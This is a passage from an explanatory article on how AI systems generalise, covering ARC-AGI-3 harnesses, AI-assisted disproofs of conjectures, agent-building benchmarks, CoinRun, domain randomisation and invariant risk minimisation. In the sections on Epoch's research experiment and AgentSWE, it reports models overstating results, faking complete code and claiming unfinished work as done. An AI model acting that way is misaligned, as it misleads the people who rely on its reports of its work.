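The best scores depend on both the model and the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the gap as a reason to doubt the higher score, but its headline goes too far. The adapter contains no information about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features, on public games that had been easier for it than the hidden ones. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models.

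Which test is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. But the people who set the baseline could remember their thoughts between moves, and a person who couldn't would struggle too, so the adapter seems closer to equal conditions for comparing models with people. The standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes for a reader with no memory, which may be why the reasoning setting matters so much there. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across the reasoning settings with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

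The drop to 62.7% comes from a change in the software around the model, but that change removes the player's memory and so makes the game harder, unlike parking the cars in Freeway. The drop is therefore not a case of brittleness. It still matters to developers who use a model in a product, because leaving out two settings can make the same model look incompetent.

Some harnesses contribute more than memory. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% with the same parameters, scored 95.35% on the public games this way. Part of the higher score came from replays, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80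 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. More importantly, people had worked out a good general strategy for such games and built it into the software. The result shows that the model could carry out the strategy, but not that it would have found the strategy itself. Two months later, Astra built models of the games' rules without being told to.

There were similar doubts about the earlier puzzles. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public part of ARC-AGI-2 by adjusting the prompts and code around GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) presents this as a test being beaten by optimisation. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 guard against memorised solutions, but developers can still train models on many similar games. Such practice can help a great deal, as it did with Lake and Baroni's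 invented grammars. It is unclear from the scores how much of the rise since July came from such practice.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules with no element of chance, and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Most smaller models can hardly play them. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78.1% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 5.81% on the games, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games. Some of these models may have had only the standard harness. Still, a model that can find a rule from examples chosen by someone else evidently can't always find one by exploring.

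### Conjectures that turned out to be false

New mathematics is unfamiliar in a different way, because nobody knows the answer when the model starts. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 that no arrangement of $n$ points in a plane could have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a suitably scaled square grid. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

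The Jacobian conjecture fell by July. It is about functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Take $F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\, y)$. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches small areas, is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

everywhere. The function can also be undone by another of the same kind, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\, v)$. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, such an inverse exists. The AI model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions, and counterexamples in every higher dimension follow from it.

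Anyone can check a counterexample of this sort by calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output, which rules out an inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

The models can't have memorised either result, because neither existed before they produced it. They may well have combined known methods in a new way, as GPT-4 combined familiar rhetorical skills in Skill-Mix, but human mathematicians do that too.

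The two results say much less about reliability. A mathematician who can check every attempt needs only one success. If a model finds the right idea once in a thousand independent attempts, 5,000 attempts will produce it at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

A driverless car with that success rate would be useless. But the models must still succeed far more often than random search on these problems, or they would not have found anything.

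### Inventing a method and building an agent

Progress is harder when checking an idea is slow or expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which models had to invent a better way to train AI. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models had never seen the paper on that method, and each could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

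This is a single comparison with a method that had already succeeded, and most methods that human researchers try would probably also fall short of it. Two newer models did better but did not match the full gain. Their training data already included the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Tests of this kind go out of date as soon as the answer enters the training data.

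*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that much of research is not like this. In each of its two case studies, agents did all the engineering for an unpublished research question, but the researchers who had posed the question rejected the result.

The largest gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases comes from software. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to build AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific documents or proving theorems. The building system receives a written requirement and, for most tasks, two example cases to test its work on as it goes. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases the building system has never seen.

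Each run gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it meets the requirement, and zero if the agent fails to start or delivers nothing usable. Let $F_D$ be the average score on the example cases and $F_{\text{new}}$ the average on the unseen ones. The difference

$$F_D - F_{\text{new}}$$

measures how much better the agent looks to its builder than it really is. In the tasks that required a complete new agent, builders sometimes finished with 90 or more on the examples. Those agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, a gap of at least 80 points.

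Chance explains some of this, because selecting the runs that did best on two cases also selects the luckiest ones. The unseen cases are also deliberately broader, and test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. But those parts are in the written requirement, so the builders had the information and often failed to act on it when no example would show the failure. Some fitted their agents to the two cases, some delivered code that looked complete but did no work when run, and some claimed to have finished things that their own records showed they had not.

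Even the strongest builders averaged only 19.1 on the unseen cases across all tasks of this kind, and 31.6 when they had to add features to an existing agent. In the remaining tasks, the builder had to improve a working agent's score on an established test, and only 13 of 25 runs did so.

A strong model can therefore write a brittle program even when it could solve many of the individual cases itself. In ARC-AGI-3, every action returns a new screen, so a wrong idea about the rules soon leads to a failed prediction. A builder in AgentSWE gets no such feedback on parts of the requirement that neither example covers, unless it writes its own test. Wang and colleagues tried giving the builders more examples, a prescribed design, an instruction to test their work and more time for each case. These changes affected the scores, but results on unseen cases stayed low under every condition.

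## What makes networks hold up better under change?

More examples barely helped the builders in AgentSWE, but varied training has worked better in video games, where a program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

### Thousands of levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced a game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. A seed number determines each level's layout, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator.

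| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Every agent was trained for 256 million steps, so the improvement came from variety, not extra training. Network design mattered too, as a smaller network solved only 90% of new levels even with an unlimited supply of training levels.

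Some games require training on many more levels. Agents that trained on 16,000 generated mazes solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels of a game to do as well on new levels as on old ones. Other agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels, much as Atari games present them. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

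### The coin that never moved

A level generator varies only what its programmers chose to vary. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so running to the end earns the same reward as getting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

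Training on more levels of the same kind does not help. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13% of the moved coins, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character running to the end of a level touches many coins by accident, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variation of the right kind in training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often. Agents can even generalise beyond the variation they were trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect them anywhere in it.

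It is hard to know beforehand how much variation in training is enough. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the top right corner. The agents kept using location as a shortcut until that region was quite large. In another maze, the target during training was always a yellow line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, because colour and shape had never varied separately in training.

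### Making reality one more variation

Robot developers use varied data to train in simulation, where practice is cheap and nothing breaks. Simulated cameras, motors and surfaces never quite match real ones, so a policy that works in the simulator may fail on the robot. Domain randomisation changes the simulator at random during training, so that the real world may look like just another variation. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings, training minimises the average loss over many settings:

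$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \xi)}\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right].$$

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on simulated pictures to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table. Each picture had random colours, patterns, lights, camera position and stray objects, and looked nothing like a photograph. Yet on 480 real webcam pictures, the networks located the shapes with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects amid clutter.

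The team placed the simulated camera by hand near the real camera's viewpoint, moved it only within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, and kept the table at one height. Later evidence suggests that camera position and table height matter a lot. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models only in simulation and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots. Varying the camera's position and the table's height helped more than varying the lighting and background.

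Developers can also randomise physics, including weight, friction and motor delays. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known success, a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube after training only in simulation. The training method automatically widened the range of variations as the policy improved.

Training with a wider range of randomised conditions is not always better, because a policy that must work at any level of friction may learn to move cautiously on every surface. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges on a walking robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the middle range, 0.27 with the wide one and 0.35 with the narrow one. Randomisation also gives no guarantee far outside the chosen range. According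 to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it can help when the real robot falls within or near the variations used in training.

### Seven changes to a robot's task

LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al., released in 2025 and published at CVPR 2026) varies the LIBERO tasks, first to test robot policies and then to retrain them. It changes seven parts of the tasks: the object layout, the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, and the image quality, for instance through blur or fog.

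Without changes, the ten models in the main test succeeded in 76% to 98% of attempts. Moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most. Pi0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera moved. New lighting and backgrounds had less effect on most of the stronger models.

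The camera can move to twice its usual distance or as much as 75 degrees around the scene, which is a large shift, although Fei and colleagues call these changes modest. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot, because it moves with the arm and keeps a steady close-up of the gripper. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera, while a version without one succeeded 16.8% of the time.

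The team then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes. The table gives the retrained model's success rates on the finished benchmark, which has 10,030 altered tasks and leaves out those that were easy for most models.

| What changed in the test | Varied in retraining? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
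| Arm's starting pose | No | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | Yes | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Image quality | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout of the objects | Extra objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tasks | | 68.1% | 79.6% |

The retraining seems to have helped mostly by covering more cases. To make the demonstrations, the team replayed LIBERO's recorded movements in altered scenes and kept the attempts that worked. A recorded movement still works under a new light or from a new camera angle, but usually not if the arm starts somewhere else or the target has moved. The model therefore saw many new views of the same movements. Retraining raised its success by 37 points on tests with a moved camera, where the angles were only 5 degrees away from those in training. It raised success by less than 9 points on tests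 where the arm started in a new pose, and the model still failed more than two thirds of those tasks.

In CoinRun, variation can also stop the shortcut from earning rewards, because moving the coin changes what the agent has to do. Moving the camera leaves the practised movement correct, so a policy can learn to recognise the new view and still repeat that movement.

Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose one change leaves a model with 60% of its successes and another leaves it with 80%. If their effects were independent, both together would leave 48%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes before the retraining, and it did consistently worse than it would have if the effects were independent. Training on one change at a time may therefore not prepare a policy for several at once.

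### Cues that are equally reliable everywhere

Developers who have data from several places can look for cues that work equally well in all of them. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background matched the label in 95% of the photographs, so the best classifier gave it a weight of 2.9. If it matches in only 85% of photographs from a second country, its best weight there is $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.7$. The animal's shape is right 90% of the time in both countries, so its best weight is 2.2 in both. A classifier with one fixed set of weights can be optimal in both countries only if it ignores the background.

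Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this into a training method. The network has a part $\Phi$ that computes features and a final classifier $\beta$ that weights them. If $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the method looks for

$$\min_{\Phi, \beta} \sum_e R_e(\Phi, \beta) \quad \text{such that } \beta \text{ minimises } R_e(\Phi, \cdot) \text{ in every environment } e.$$

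This is hard to solve directly, so in practice training adds a penalty, $\lambda \lVert \nabla_\beta R_e \rVert^2$, which grows when a change to the final weights would reduce the loss in one of the environments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses the method. It assumes unlimited data from each environment, so that any failure would come from the method itself. If the observations are a linear mixture of the underlying features, the method works when there are more environments than unreliable features. With fewer environments, some combination of unreliable features can look reliable.

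For example, suppose that grass and sunlight are both unreliable cues for telling cows from camels in photographs from two countries. Grass scores +3 on average for cows and −3 for camels in the first country, but only +1 and −1 in the second. Sunlight scores +1 and −1 in the first country, and +3 and −3 in the second. The two scores then add up to +4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries. If the random variation is also the same, the method accepts this sum as a stable cue, although it could be reversed in a third country. Real photographs have far more than two unreliable features, and developers rarely have as many separate environments as there are such features.

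The result for nonlinear networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a network that ignores the unreliable features on nearly all the training data but uses them, like an ordinarily trained network, wherever the data look different enough. In a large problem, this barely raises the penalty. If the unreliable features reverse in a new environment, the network's accuracy falls almost to zero. The proof shows that such a network exists, not that training will find it. But invariant risk minimisation can rule it out only if the training environments roughly cover all the possible ones, and then ordinary training should do about as well. This fits the experiment by Aubin and colleagues, in which the method did no better than ordinary training on the cow problem.

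### Building knowledge into the system

Developers can build their knowledge of the domain into the system. The object-centric agents in HackAtari, for example, barely reacted to new colours because they worked from a list of objects. But someone had to decide what counts as an object and write a program to find those objects.

Convolutional layers build in a more general fact. They apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so if the picture $x$ shifts, the layer's output shifts with it:

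$$f(\text{shift}(x)) = \text{shift}(f(x)).$$

A network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can therefore detect one in another without further examples. This helps only if an ear means the same thing in both places.

A small hint in the input can help a network generalise. A CoinRun agent has to know how fast its character is moving, which a single frame does not show. Cobbe and Klimov's team painted two small squares in the corner of the screen, with colours that showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed. Agents given these squares learned fastest and generalised better than agents that had to work out the speed from several frames.

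In robotics, engineers often keep the physics equations they trust and train a model only for the rest. A survey by He and Xu (2026), *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describes a simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal that kept the standard equations for rigid bodies but used a learned network to model the motors. Policies trained in this simulator worked on the real robot without further training and could get it back on its feet after a fall. This approach is weaker where the equations are poor. Simulators model touch badly, for instance, because it depends on fine details of a surface that the robot's description leaves out.

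### Must a robust agent understand its world?

A causal model records what influences what and how strongly, so it can predict the results of an outside change. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned such a model.

Regret, $\delta$, measures how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. If $\delta = 0$ under every change in the range, then for almost all tasks the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its score. For a small positive $\delta$, the reconstruction error grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions after a change.

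The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor gains one point for treating a sick patient and loses one for treating a healthy patient. We do not know what share $q$ of patients are sick, but we can cure a random share $r$ of all patients beforehand and tell the doctor what $r$ is. The best policy is to treat as long as $(1-r)q > 1/2$. If the doctor stops treating when $r$ reaches 0.375, then $q$ must be $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. By intervening on other variables in the same way, we could recover how they influence one another.

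The theorem relies on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, although it may be told what has changed. Its decisions must also not affect the environment, which is true of classifying photographs but not of most games or robot tasks. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends it.

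In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved a related result for agents that do act on their environment and can pursue many different goals. They assumed a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can observe completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. Let $n$ be the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Its choices then reveal the probability of each result of each action, with an error that shrinks roughly as

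$$O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

when $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. The team also recovered fairly accurate models from agents in a simulated world with 20 states, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

An agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. If two things always change together, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until something changes only one of them.

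An agent that has a model of its world can still fail, because it plans badly or because the model has a gap. Richens and colleagues' theorem allows large relative errors for rare events in any imperfect agent, so a capable agent can fail in an unusual situation. The theorems also imply that if the training data is not enough to determine whether one thing causes another, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change without further assumptions. They do not provide a way to train an agent that has the model.

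### Keeping more, and learning later

Training discards cues that its task does not need, so a network with richer features may have other cues to use when one fails. Evidence from CLIP and from retraining the last layer supports this, at least when the broad training data happened to include the cue that later became important. The evidence from robotics is mixed. Tobin and colleagues expected to need a network already trained on real photographs, but random starting parameters usually worked as well. He and Xu cite studies in which carefully tuned networks trained only on data for the target robot matched networks that started with general visual features. Pooling data can also introduce new shortcuts, since a network may learn to recognise which dataset an example came from, as the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals.

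The other option is to let the network keep learning while it is in use. The big world hypothesis is a general argument for this, and Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent with long-term goals will need to do some of its learning while in use.

The main difficulty is forgetting. Suppose a tiny network has two weights and outputs $w_1 + w_2$ for an old input and $w_1$ for a new one. The correct output for both is 2. After training on the old input, both weights are 1, which gives $1 + 1 = 2$. Training on the new input raises $w_1$ to 2 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $w_2$ does not affect the new output. The output for the old input is now $2 + 1 = 3$. Weights of 2 and 0 would give the correct output for both inputs, but nothing in the new data pushes $w_2$ towards 0. Mixing in the old example would fix this, if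 the developer still has it.

Large models can also lose old skills when they are trained on new tasks. He and Xu report that training a vision-language model to control a robot can erode the understanding of pictures and words that was the reason for using it. They recommend testing old skills after every adaptation, because a model can improve on the new task while losing them.

Some systems avoid forgetting by adapting without changing their parameters, as the models in ARC-AGI-3 did with their notes. Rapid motor adaptation, a method described by He and Xu, lets a four-legged robot estimate the conditions around it from its recent movements and adjust within a fraction of a second. A humanoid robot called Digit learned to adapt in a similar way in a randomised simulator, then recovered from disturbances while walking outdoors. This approach still depends on the simulator having included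 conditions similar enough to the real ones.

### What developers must know beforehand

The remedies differ most in how much developers must know about a change before it happens, and in what the system needs afterwards.

| Remedy | Needed before the change | Needed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied data | Which details may change, and roughly how far | Nothing |
| Invariance across environments | Data sorted by environment, with enough environments to expose every unreliable cue | Nothing |
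| Built-in structure | A fact about the domain that will stay true | Nothing |
| Causal or world model | Data that reveal what causes what | Information about what changed |
| Richer features | Broad data that include the useful cue | Often a few examples to adjust the weights |
| Continued learning | Little about the change itself | Feedback, time and a way to limit forgetting |

Suppose the rubber on a robot's gripper wears smooth. If a developer expected this and varied friction in the simulator during training, the robot would cope from the first day. Otherwise, it has to learn from its mistakes, such as dropping bottles. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a driverless car cannot learn to handle an unusual tow truck this way, because a mistake could cause a crash.
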